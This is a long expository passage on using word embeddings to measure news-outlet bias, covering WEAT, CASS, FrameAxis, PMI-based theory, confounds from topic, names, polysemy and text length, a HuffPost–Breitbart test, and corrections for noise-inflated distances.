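For an outlet, X might hold words for Democrats, Y words for Republicans, A favourable words and B unfavourable ones. Suppose the two Democratic words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two Republican words 0.02 and −0.02. The means differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation of all four associations is about 0.045, so d is about 1.79, out of a maximum of 2.

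A score of zero means that the two groups have the same average association with the attributes, but the outlet may not be neutral about either group. An outlet that writes about both parties with equal contempt scores zero, which seems right for measuring partisan slant but would be wrong for a study of cynicism.

The effect size, d, is also a poor measure of how strongly an outlet leans. If all four associations in the example were ten times smaller, the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and d would still be 1.79. Because d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, an outlet with a faint but consistent preference can score as high as a heavily biased one. For ranking outlets, the difference before dividing by the standard deviation, 0.08 in the example, is more informative.

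To test whether a difference could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues reshuffle the target words into two groups of equal size and count how often the reshuffled difference is larger than the real one. With vectors trained on 840 billion words from the web, flower words scored as more pleasant than insect words, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect size for people taking the psychological test was 1.35, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The researchers replicated every human association they tested.

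Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan took each word list from the psychological study they were replicating, as they explained in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. This left them little room to adjust the lists until the expected result appeared, an advantage that researchers studying news outlets usually lack.

More recent work casts doubt on some WEAT results. In many embedding spaces the vectors point in similar directions, so even unrelated words have a positive cosine. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescaled the spaces of seven models so that the vectors varied equally in every direction, and ran ten standard WEATs before and after. Of the 70 results, 22 changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse. Some effects also changed sign in GPT-2, an early language model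 whose vectors are extremely close in direction.

Word2vec's space was the least crowded of the seven, but three of its ten results still lost significance after rescaling. It isn't clear whether to trust the original or the rescaled results, because rescaling brought word2vec's cosines closer to human judgements of similarity on one benchmark and further from them on two others. A lean that appears both before and after rescaling is more trustworthy than one that appears in only one set of results.

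### An early test on television news

Six years before WEAT, the psychologists Holtzman, Schott and colleagues (2011) applied the same kind of double comparison to broadcasters in *Exploring Media Bias with Semantic Analysis Tools*. Their method, Contrast Analysis of Semantic Similarity (CASS), uses an older kind of word vector, made by counting how often a word shares a sentence with each of a large set of other words. The similarity r of two words is the correlation between their counts.

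The method first compares associations within one channel:

[r(republicans, good) − r(republicans, bad)] − [r(democrats, good) − r(democrats, bad)]

A positive result indicates a lean towards the Republicans. The formula subtracts similarities because a single one is hard to interpret. On the channels studied, the favourable words were about three times as common as the unfavourable ones, so nearly any word might be close to "good". Suppose a channel's four similarities, in the order of the formula, are 0.50, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.40. "Republicans" is closer to "good" than to "bad", but the difference is larger for "democrats", so the result is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, a lean towards the Democrats.

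The second step is to compare these results across channels. Holtzman and colleagues considered this comparison more meaningful than any channel's own score, because a CASS score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the reporting is objective. If one party has a run of scandals, accurate reports will put its name near unfavourable words. "Conservative" can also mean cautious, which has its own pleasant or unpleasant associations. Such effects cancel in the difference between two channels if they are equally strong in both.

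The researchers collected transcripts of 2008 political coverage from three American cable channels, with about 48 million words from CNN, 10 million from Fox News and 8 million from MSNBC. They used four words for each of the four concepts, such as "great" and "best" alongside "good", and averaged the scores from all 256 combinations. MSNBC scored −0.028, CNN −0.003 and Fox News +0.021. CNN's score was indistinguishable from zero, and all three differences between channels were statistically significant. Most people would expect this order, with MSNBC the most liberal and Fox News the most conservative.

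They also compared the hosts of a Fox News debate programme, the conservative Sean Hannity and the liberal Alan Colmes. Colmes scored −0.030 and Hannity −0.007, so the method again ordered them correctly. But Hannity's score didn't differ significantly from zero and was, if anything, on the liberal side. Few viewers would call Hannity neutral, so this result supports the researchers' warning about zero.

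For comparison, the researchers tried a simplified version of an existing measure, which scores a channel by the politics of the think tanks it mentions. It gave similar results to CASS but was less reliable when they split the transcripts into ten parts (0.83, against 0.94 for CASS, where 1 is perfect). It also had two possible midpoints, taken from the US Congress before and after 1994, and CNN had a significant liberal bias with one but not with the other.

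The study is encouraging but limited evidence. Guessing would put three channels in the right order one time in six. The significance tests, which reshuffled sentences between channels, make chance an unlikely explanation for the differences. But the differences may not be bias, since channels that covered different events would also differ significantly. A later test of axis scores on 47 outlets is more demanding.

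### Allowing for how common the chosen words are

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, and in word2vec a vector's length depends partly on how common the word is. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that this can make an unbiased word appear biased. Suppose "immigration" has length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both "legal" and "illegal". By the paper's definition, it is unbiased between the two. But if the lengths of "legal" and "illegal" are 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and WEAT registers an association of 0.1 with "legal". The problem is small for pairs that are about equally common, such as "man" and "woman", but an outlet may well print "illegal" far more often than "legal".

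Their alternative, the relational inner product association, leaves the word's vector at its full length:

β(w) = w·b

For one pair of words x and y, b is their difference scaled to length 1, (x − y)/‖x − y‖. For several pairs, b is the main direction their differences share (the first principal component).

The advantage of this score is that zero has a concrete meaning. Word2vec's training makes the dot product of a word and a neighbour approximate the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Subtracting one such logarithm from another leaves, up to a constant factor,

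log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. The score is therefore zero when w is equally likely to turn up near either word. If "immigration" makes up 1% of the words near "illegal" and 1% of those near "legal", it scores zero, even if the outlet prints "illegal" ten times as often. If the first share rises to 2%, the score leans towards "illegal".

This holds exactly only if the vectors reproduce the co-occurrences in the text perfectly, which they don't in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia's text with those in word2vec vectors trained on it. The average strength of the association hardly changed across 200 neutral words, but for 68 stereotyped words it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the text (−0.063) but male in the vectors (+0.162). If a sign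 can flip in vectors trained on all of Wikipedia, the sign of a single word in vectors trained on one outlet's much smaller corpus is weak evidence, and a researcher should check it against the articles.

The method also needs words in pairs. For gender the pairs are obvious, but the favourable and unfavourable words for a political cause seldom match up one to one. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) warns that the choice of pairing can change the scores considerably, so it reports the lowest, median and highest score over all possible pairs. Reporting this range is sensible for any axis.

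### Averaging over everything an outlet prints

FrameAxis, a method described by Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, scores a whole text instead of selected target words. Each axis is the difference between the vectors of two antonyms, such as "illegal" and "legal". Every word w in the text has a cosine c_w with the axis, and the text's bias is the average of these cosines, weighted by the number of times n_w that each word occurs:

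B = Σ n_w c_w / Σ n_w

Kwak and colleagues take all the vectors from one ready-made space, so the score depends on how often an outlet uses each word, not how it uses the word. The same is true of the averaged document vectors described earlier.

Even words that express no bias can score closer to one end of the direction, so a raw B of zero has no special meaning. In the vectors that Kwak and colleagues used, "food" has a cosine of 0.43 with "savory" and only 0.16 with "unsavory", so any text about food would seem to praise it. They remove such topic words and then subtract the average B of 1,000 random samples drawn from all the texts together. If an outlet's B is 0.017 and the samples average 0.005, its adjusted score is 0.012. An adjusted score of zero means that the outlet is typical of the collection, so adding conservative outlets to the collection would make every other outlet look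 more liberal.

Kwak and colleagues also compute an intensity, which is the average squared gap between the words' cosines and the bias of the whole collection:

I = Σ n_w (c_w − B_all)² / Σ n_w

This helps distinguish between outlets with a bias score of zero. An outlet that constantly argues about whether immigration is legal, using words from both ends equally, can have the same score as one that never raises the question, but its intensity will be higher.

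The method was tried on 50,073 headlines from 572 liberal and conservative outlets. On immigration, conservative outlets leaned more towards "illegal" than liberal ones did and had a higher intensity. These averages fit expectations, but the sign of a single headline's score is only loosely tied to partisanship. The headline closest to "legal" was "Why Trump's Immigration Order is Legal and Constitutional", from the conservative National Review. The one closest to "illegal" was a Wall Street Journal news report that the government would stop deporting some illegal immigrants. The axis measures talk of legality, and its link to a political side depends on who or what is being called legal.

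### Choosing the words means choosing the bias

A signed score requires somebody to choose the words that define the direction, and that choice determines in advance which biases the score can detect. Outlet C in the first example scored zero on the sympathetic-to-hostile axis because it differed only in subject matter. If that subject were crime instead of farm labour, so that C mentioned immigrants mainly in reports of arrests, many readers would call its choice of stories biased. C could still score zero if its wording were no more hostile than the reference's. Plain distance would detect the difference without identifying what it was.

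The choice of words used to define the axis can also decide the result. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that "door" scores as more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female if they are "man" and "woman". This is an extreme case because each set has only one word, whereas Caliskan and colleagues used at least six. Longer lists reduce the risk but don't remove the analyst's influence, since the same person usually writes the whole list.

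Some researchers try to avoid choosing a direction themselves. Kwak and colleagues can run FrameAxis on 1,621 pairs of antonyms from a dictionary database and keep the pairs on which a text stands out. But at their significance threshold of 5%, about 81 pairs would stand out by chance, and someone still has to decide which of the rest are political. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) goes further by generating the association tests automatically. Crowdworkers confirmed that the biases it found largely matched human stereotypes. But the search began with a list of people's names from the US Social Security Administration, which suits a study of stereotypes about groups of people but not a study of a newspaper's views on taxes.

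## What does the distance contain besides bias?

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, so anything that changes an outlet's word combinations can change its distance from the reference. Bias does this, but so do the outlet's subjects, genre and house style, the years its articles come from, the people it writes about, and words with more than one meaning.

### What word2vec's training aims at

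Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products skip-gram with negative sampling would arrive at if its training succeeded perfectly. Take a target word w and a neighbour c, and let k again be the number of random words drawn for each true pair. Let #(w, c) be the number of true pairs of w and c, #(w) and #(c) the number of true pairs that contain each word, and |D| the number of all true pairs. If the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, it will meet w and c as a false pair about

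k × #(w) × #(c) / |D|

times. The error is smallest when the estimated probability σ(c·w) equals the share of true pairs among all pairs of w and c, true and false. Solving for the dot product gives

w·c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

The first term, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would by chance.

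Suppose an outlet's text yields 10 million pairs, of which 10,000 have "immigration" as the target and 20,000 have "crisis" as the neighbour. The two words would be paired about 20 times by chance, but they are paired 200 times. With k = 5, the program trains on 200 true pairs of these words and about 100 false ones. Its best estimate of the probability that such a pair is true is 2/3, which corresponds to a dot product of log(200/100) = 0.69. If the words are paired only 20 times in a reference corpus of the same size, the best estimate is 20/120 and the dot product is −1.61.

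These values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Word2vec in effect factorizes this table, which means it looks for short vectors whose dot products reproduce the values. For the 189,533 words that Levy and Goldberg kept from Wikipedia, the table has about 36 billion cells. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can't reproduce them all, so training only approximates the table, giving more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones. Levy and Goldberg found that, with k = 5, training missed the best possible value of its objective by 39% with vectors of 100 numbers and by 7% with vectors of 1,000.

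The table records how often words occur together, but not why. One outlet's columnists may call immigration a crisis, while another outlet quotes a minister who does. Only the first outlet has taken a side, but if "immigration" and "crisis" occur together equally often in both, the two outlets have the same value in that cell.

### Topics dominate the space

Short vectors can't hold the whole table, so it matters which parts they keep. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified word2vec whose outcome can be calculated directly from the counts. This version learns the space one direction at a time, starting with the directions that account for most of the departures from chance. Trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified and ordinary versions learned much the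 same directions.

In the ordinary word2vec space, the words closest to the strongest direction were personal names, such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". Those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "adjacent" and "located". Karkada and colleagues interpret the three as biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The hundredth direction had no recognisable meaning. No newspaper has Wikipedia's mix of biographies and articles about places, so a newspaper's strongest directions are likely to differ from Wikipedia's whatever the newspaper's politics.

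*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) shows mathematically how far topics can determine word vectors. The proof assumes that every document is a mixture of topics, say 70% politics and 30% economics, and that each word is an independent draw from that mixture. If the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence ratios exactly, the distance between two words depends only on how their frequencies vary across topics. For example, if "tariff" is half as common as "trade" in every topic, the two words have the same vector. The same result holds, with limited distortion, for the logarithms of these ratios, which word2vec aims to reproduce.

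The proof applies to the table, not to the vectors that training produces, and it assumes that every pair of words occurs together at least sometimes. A more serious limit for news is that the model has no sentences or word order. Slant can appear in it only as a separate topic, with hostile coverage of immigration as one topic and sympathetic coverage as another. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out slant in word vectors, but it means that their geometry can't be used to tell slant from subject matter.

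Freyaldenhoven also has a result for averaged vectors, and it needs fewer assumptions. In his model, each topic has a fixed point in the vector space, and the expected average of a document's word vectors is the average of these points, weighted by each topic's share of the document. This is true of any set of word vectors, even random ones. The model therefore implies that researchers who score outlets by averaging all their words in a shared space, as in the method described earlier, are comparing mixtures of topics.

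### Events, names and double meanings

Historical linguists have found the same problem in individual words. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (2021) examined words that its models had wrongly flagged as changing meaning between two periods of German text. One was "Angriffswaffe" (offensive weapon), which referred to swords and spears in the earlier texts and to nuclear weapons in the later ones. Its neighbouring words changed even though its meaning stayed the same. The German words for "ostracism" and "to die out" were wrongly flagged for the same reason.

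News should be especially prone to this, because so much of it covers particular people and events. *Short-Term Meaning Shift* (2018) examined words whose cosine distance between two points in time was above 0.25 even though people saw no change in their meaning. Most had come to refer almost exclusively to one person or event. Similarly, if an outlet follows the trial of a nurse for a year, its vector for "nurse" will move towards "verdict" and "prosecutor", even if its coverage has no slant for or against nurses. According to the paper, these effects should shrink when a word occurs more often and in more varied contexts. They should therefore matter most for small outlets and short periods.

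Genre and house style can also change a word's position in the embedding. A newspaper that writes "Mr" before every surname creates thousands of word pairs that an encyclopedia lacks. News reports often use "said" and "yesterday", which become neighbours of whatever the reports are about. The period a corpus covers matters too. "Virus" had different neighbours in the news in 2015 than in 2020, while a Wikipedia article may cover a century of epidemics.

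Words with several meanings add to the distance even when an outlet uses each meaning exactly as the reference does. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that, under a simplified model of how text arises, a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by their frequency:

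v ≈ [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the number of times the word occurs in each sense. Suppose the two senses of "strike", a walkout and a military attack, have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An outlet that covers many labour disputes uses the first sense 80% of the time, and the reference uses it 20% of the time. Their vectors for "strike" are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The cosine is 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, so the distance is 0.53, even though the outlet and the reference use each sense in the same way.

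To test the formula, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated Wikipedia words into artificial words with two meanings and trained new vectors for them. With GloVe, a method closely related to word2vec, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.91 for 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 for 30,000. The formula is therefore a good approximation.

A difference in text length can look like a political difference. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit. That study had found that conservatives' comments, but not liberals', became more alike after late 2022, as measured by the average cosine similarity between comments. But the conservatives' comments had also shrunk, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then levelled off.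 When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps. When they compared only comments of similar length, no significant difference remained.

That study used vectors from DeBERTa, which is newer than word2vec and represents whole comments. Word2vec learns from windows of a few words, so article length should matter much less when researchers train a separate space for each outlet. It matters more if they average word vectors article by article, because a short article's average varies more by chance. The replacement test is still instructive because the original difference was statistically significant and had a plausible political interpretation.

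### Why the total can't be divided up

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, object to the habit of taking a geometric quantity, such as cosine distance, and giving it the name of a social concept without checking that it measures the concept. They first suppose, generously, that a vector keeps the thing of interest and everything else in separate coordinates. Let c stand for the first group of coordinates, here bias, and z for the second, such as topic and style. The squared distance between two texts i and j is then

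‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

A squared distance of 0.25 could consist of 0.24 from bias and 0.01 from topic, or the other way round, and the total does not show which. Bias and topic are unlikely to separate so neatly in a real embedding space. If each vector is still written as a bias part plus a remainder, the squared distance then has a third term, 2(cᵢ − cⱼ)·(zᵢ − zⱼ). This term can be negative, so a difference in topic could even cancel a difference in bias.

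Cosine distance has the same problem, which large topic coordinates make worse. In this invented example, the first coordinate represents bias and the other two represent topic.

| Texts | First vector | Second vector | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite bias, same topics | (1, 5, 0) | (−1, 5, 0) | 24/26 = 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Same bias, different topics | (1, 5, 0) | (1, 4, 3) | 21/26 = 0.81 | 0.19 |

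The two texts that agree politically are more than twice as far apart as the two that are opposed.

If the coordinates were separate, a researcher could look at c and ignore z. But Li and colleagues, following earlier work on representation learning, argue that a program can't be relied on to find this separation from text alone. They suppose that a few independent hidden factors generate each document, and that one of them is the factor of interest. The factors follow bell curves of equal width, so a plot of many documents by their hidden factors is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. This means that for every account in which one axis is bias and another is topic, a rotated account in which both axes mix the two predicts exactly the same texts. A program that sees only the texts has no evidence for choosing between them.

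This depends on the assumptions. If the factors had different distributions, the cloud might not be round, and the rotation could leave traces in the text. Word2vec doesn't fit this kind of model, so the result isn't a theorem about word2vec. But the proposition does refute the idea that a good enough program must find bias as a separate quantity if it reads enough. Outside information, such as human labels or the opposed word lists behind an axis score, can distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones, though a word list can also mix bias and topic.

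*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) describes a further ambiguity in word2vec. Training depends only on the dot products between target vectors and neighbour vectors, so stretching all the target vectors along one axis and shrinking all the neighbour vectors along it to compensate gives an equally good solution. Suppose the target vectors for "tax" and "law" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every target vector and halving it for every neighbour vector leaves the training error unchanged, but "tax" is now (2, 1) and "law" is (2, −1), and their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

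A rotation between two spaces can't undo such a stretch, so it would appear as distance between the outlet and the reference. Levy and Goldberg note that word2vec's training favours neither set of vectors, so extreme stretching is unlikely in practice. Still, the cosines depend on how the program reached its solution as well as on the text.

### How much of a score can topic explain?

Li and colleagues tested their concerns on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They used a classifier to estimate, from each comment's embedding, the probability that people would label the comment as grateful. They then tried to predict this probability from features that were supposed to be unrelated to gratitude. Length and style features, such as the number of exclamation marks, explained only 2% of its variance. Topic features explained 78%, and adding length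 and style to them made almost no difference.

The 78% can't be read as the share of the score that is contamination, because the topic, length and style features also detect gratitude. The researchers computed the topic features from the words of the comments, so these features could register "thanks". The comments with the highest scores were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks", and a good measure of gratitude should respond to these words. Together, the three sets of features ranked a random comment that people had labelled grateful above a random other comment 96.6% of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3%.

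The same difficulty arises with news, and it is partly a matter of definition. An outlet that reports every crime by an immigrant and few by anyone else differs from Wikipedia in its topics, but this difference is also gatekeeping bias. Removing all differences that topic can explain would remove this bias too, while leaving them in would make a farming weekly look biased. Researchers can't calculate from the vectors which topic differences count as bias. They have to decide this before they can say how much of a distance is contamination.

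Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts, such as ideology and hate. By their criteria, none fully showed that its measure was distinct from things like topic and style. Eleven had partial evidence and six had none. Li and colleagues therefore propose a protocol for validating such measures.

### A direct test on HuffPost and Breitbart

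The most direct evidence about news comes from *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, which tested whether biased words move more than others. Spinde and three colleagues collected articles published between 2010 and 2020, about 101,000 from HuffPost (68 million words) and 81,000 from Breitbart (39 million). They trained a skip-gram space on each outlet's articles, with vectors of 300 numbers and a window of eight words on either side. They used hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary in a tree, instead of negative sampling. Levy and Goldberg's formula therefore doesn't apply exactly, but this method also learns only from which words occur together.

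To connect the two spaces, the researchers fitted an unrestricted linear map from HuffPost to Breitbart. They fitted one version on the 3,000 most frequent words and another on the whole shared vocabulary of about 30,000. The median cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.48 with the first map and 0.56 with the second. They kept the second because it left fewer words far apart. This criterion is reasonable if most distances are errors, but it also favours a map that hides real differences, because the fit included the biased words.

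The researchers then went through the 1,000 words with the lowest similarity by hand.

| Kind of word | Number among the 1,000 most distant |
|---|---|
| Names and surnames | 387 |
| Short words (abbreviations or noise) | 59 |
| Words that could carry bias | 172 |
| All others | 382 |

Names were by far the largest identifiable group. This makes sense because the embedding of a surname such as "Jones" depends on which Joneses an outlet writes about. It also fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that names form the strongest direction in Wikipedia's embedding space. If a researcher averages distances over the whole vocabulary, including names, much of the score may reflect who was in the news.

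The 172 possible bias words are 31% of the 554 words that remain after removing names and short words, or 17% of the full thousand. (The paper's conclusion gives lower figures, about 25% and 15%.) The researchers take the 31% as a sign that the approach is effective, but it means little unless we know what share of a random sample of the vocabulary they would have judged capable of carrying bias. If that share were also about 31%, distance would not help find bias.

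The main test measured how far words already chosen as biased had moved. The researchers took 87 seed words from descriptions of left-wing and right-wing issues, such as "welfare" and "abortion", looked up the twenty nearest words to each, and picked out those that conveyed a strong opinion. Four student volunteers checked the list, and a word stayed on it only if at least three agreed. The researchers also tried Hube and Fetahu's longer list of bias words, 3,334 of which were in the shared vocabulary.

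| Words | Median cosine similarity between the outlets | Median distance compared with words of similar frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked bias words | 0.60 | 0.05 closer |
| Hube and Fetahu's list | 0.52 | 0.03 further apart |
| Whole shared vocabulary | 0.56 | – |

The hand-picked words had slightly higher similarities than the whole vocabulary, and the words on the longer list had only slightly lower similarities. The study found no statistically significant support for its hypothesis.

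*Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles* offers several explanations for this. The researchers considered their data too scarce, especially for Breitbart, whose vectors scored only 38% on a standard set of analogies, against 50% for HuffPost's. They tried only one embedding method, word2vec. A very small group of non-native English speakers selected the bias words. The mapping may also have been poor, and perhaps no linear map would have fitted well. The researchers also suspected that joining phrases into single units had added noise, but phrases were closer across the outlets than single words were, with a median similarity of 0.62 against 0.55.

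Besides these weaknesses, the idea of measuring bias through loaded words may itself be wrong. Such words may have similar neighbours in both outlets because partisans on each side use them in the same way against different people. If HuffPost calls Republicans "corrupt" and Breitbart calls Democrats "corrupt", the word appears near mentions of scandals, bribes and investigations in both. The differences that the researchers noticed most were around the names of disputed issues, such as "immigration", "border", "welfare" and "abortion". These words express less opinion than "corrupt", but the outlets report different things about the issues they name. If so, it may be better to measure how outlets write about issues than how they use loaded words, although differences in subject matter would then be even harder to exclude.

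The distance also reflected double meanings. "Nut" was close to foods in HuffPost's embedding space and to words such as "horrid" and "hater" in Breitbart's. Much of this distance probably comes from HuffPost's recipes, though the outlets may well also differ in how often they insult people.

The study compared HuffPost and Breitbart with each other and had no neutral reference, so a word that both outlets use with a similar slant would have a small distance even if both were far from neutral usage. Biased words might therefore still stand out in a comparison with Wikipedia. But that distance would also include differences between a news site and an encyclopedia. Comparing HuffPost with Breitbart largely avoids this problem because both are news sites that covered American politics in the same decade.

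## How large is the distance when there is no bias at all?

If a researcher split one newspaper's articles at random into two piles and measured the distance between them, the distance would not be zero. The piles contain different sentences, so each gives a slightly different estimate of how the newspaper uses a word. These errors don't cancel out, because a distance can't be negative. They make every outlet look further from the reference than it is, and the effect is largest for the outlets with the least text.

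### Why noise adds distance

The effect is easiest to calculate when a word's vector is an average. A researcher can give each occurrence of "immigration" its own vector, for example by averaging ready-made vectors of the words around it, and then average over all the occurrences in an outlet. Let μ be the average that the outlet would have if it went on publishing in the same way for ever, and ν the same for the reference. The averages from the text that actually exists, x̄ and ȳ, miss these by random errors e and f:

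x̄ = μ + e and ȳ = ν + f

The squared distance between them is

‖x̄ − ȳ‖² = ‖μ − ν‖² + 2(μ − ν)·(e − f) + ‖e − f‖²

Over many samples the errors average zero, so the middle term does too. The last term is a square, so it can only add. If the errors in the two texts are independent, its average is the average squared length of e plus that of f. As with any average, this squared error equals the variance of single observations divided by their number. Therefore

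E‖x̄ − ȳ‖² = ‖μ − ν‖² + V_x/n + V_y/m

where n and m are the numbers of occurrences in the outlet and the reference. V_x and V_y are the total variances, meaning how much the vectors of single occurrences vary around their average, summed over all coordinates.

In the following example the total variance is 1, and the reference is so large that its own term is negligible.

| Outlet | Uses of the word | True squared distance | Added by noise | Expected score |
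|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Large | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| Small, identical to the reference | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first two outlets are equally far from the reference, but the small one's measured distance is about three times the large one's. Even the third outlet, which uses the word exactly as the reference does, has a measured distance about twice the large one's. An outlet would need 2,000 uses of the word to bring the noise down to a tenth of the true distance. In 9 million words of news, a word that just meets Hamilton and colleagues' frequency threshold occurs about 90 times.

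Averaging over a thousand words would give a steadier score than a single word does, but the score would be just as inflated, because noise adds a positive term to each word's distance. Enlarging the Wikipedia corpus would also do little to reduce the inflation, since it reduces only the reference corpus's noise term.

This problem affects signed scores less. For a fixed direction a, the expected value of (x̄ − ȳ)·a is (μ − ν)·a, because errors towards one end of the axis cancel errors towards the other on average. A small outlet's score is then imprecise but not systematically too high.

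### Subtracting the noise

Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, derived this result for comparisons of word vectors between groups of people. In their example, the true vector of "immigration" for Republicans in Congress is (0, 1), and a sample of Democrats' speech gives (−0.1, 1.2), so the estimated distance is 0.224. If the Democrats' true vector is also (0, 1), the true distance is zero, and any error in estimating their vector makes the estimated distance greater than zero.

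The researchers demonstrated the problem on tweets containing the word "children", which they assigned to two groups at random so that the true distance was zero. They split the tweets equally in one comparison and 90 to 10 in the other. With N tweets and a total variance of 1, the formula gives 4/N for the equal split and about 11.1/N for the unequal one, 2.8 times as much. As they raised N from 200 to 10,000, both distances shrank, but the distance for the unequal split stayed much larger in relative terms. Collecting more data for every outlet therefore doesn't make small outlets comparable with large ones when the true distances are close to zero.

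Their correction estimates the noise and subtracts it:

corrected squared distance = Σ (d_k² − s_k²), summed over the coordinates k

Here d_k is the difference between the two averages in coordinate k, and s_k is the standard error of that difference. For the small outlet in the table, the squared standard errors add up to about 0.01, and subtracting them from 0.015 leaves the true value of 0.005. In simulations with 50 coordinates, the average of the corrected estimates matched the true squared distance for both equal and unequal groups.

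Green and colleagues also compared Democrats' and Republicans' use of "people" in 5.5 million tweets by 72,389 users. The corrected estimates were accurate on average even in small samples, but they varied widely between samples. The correction removes the systematic advantage of large outlets, but estimates for outlets with little text remain imprecise.

The corrected squared distance can also be negative, which Green and colleagues advise reading as no difference. If a researcher takes the square root to get back to an ordinary distance and keeps the sign, corrected values of 0.0001 and −0.0001 become 0.01 and −0.01, so estimates that were close to zero split into two clusters on either side of it. Correcting cosine similarity has the same drawback and doesn't remove the error completely. These problems are a good reason to report outlet scores as squared distances.

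The standard errors must also allow for occurrences that resemble each other. A hundred uses of "immigration" in four long articles contain much less information than a hundred uses in separate articles. If the researcher treats them as independent, the standard errors will be too small and the correction will subtract too little. Green and colleagues account for repeated tweets by the same user by clustering their standard errors by user, and a researcher studying news could cluster by article or columnist. *conText*, a free package for the statistics language R, reports the original squared distance, the corrected one and the estimated noise.

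Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) traces the excess distance to multiplying the noise by itself. One way to avoid this is to split each text into two halves and multiply the difference found in the first halves by the difference found in the second:

(x̄₁ − ȳ₁)·(x̄₂ − ȳ₂)

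The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages zero and only the true squared distance remains. Green and colleagues consider this approach functionally equivalent to their own correction but harder to extend to complicated designs.

### What remains after shuffling the text

Vectors from separate word2vec trainings aren't simple averages, so the formula above doesn't apply to them directly. Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, a paper that Dubossarsky (2018) reprints in full, proved a result that covers any kind of word vector. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 for the same word, from two independent samples of the same kind of text. Since ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), the cosine distance is half the squared distance. The expected squared distance is twice the total variance, so

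E[1 − cos(x, y)] = total variance of x

If each of 300 coordinates has a variance of 0.001, the expected cosine distance is 0.3, even when the word's use hasn't changed. In trained spaces, random starting values also contribute to this variance.

To see how much noise real measurements contain, Dubossarsky and colleagues built texts in which no word could have changed its meaning. They took 10 million five-word snippets of English fiction from Google Books for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. They shuffled the snippets among the decades, so every "decade" contained the same mixture of old and new text. The average distance between successive decades fell, as expected, but remained significantly above zero.

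The distances that remained were also correlated with word frequency. The correlation was −0.748 in the real decades, where rarer words seemed to have changed more, and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variance in the distances between the real decades and 56% between the shuffled ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues ran a second test on 30 random samples from 1999 alone and found a correlation of −0.793.

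They concluded that the link between frequency and change of meaning, which Hamilton and colleagues had proposed as a law, is largely an artefact. Some of it may be real, since frequency explained somewhat more in the real decades. These figures come from vectors made by compressing a table of PMI values, but they report similar results with word2vec in the 1999 test. Compression seems to cause much of the problem, because it distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones. Without compression, the correlation in the 1999 samples was only −0.295.

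The shuffled texts also provide a baseline. *Time-Out* (2019) treats the average distance in the real texts as change plus noise and the average distance in the shuffled texts as noise alone, so it estimates real change by subtracting the second from the first. An outlet's score could use the same subtraction. To estimate the noise, the researcher would pool the outlet's articles with the reference's, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, train an embedding space on each, and align the two spaces.

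*Time-Out* also reduces the noise by avoiding alignment. It trains a single space in which each target word has a separate vector for each period, while each neighbouring word has one vector shared across all periods. For news, "immigration" would have one vector for Breitbart and another for Wikipedia in the same space. The method produced less noise than aligned spaces in all five comparisons between decades.

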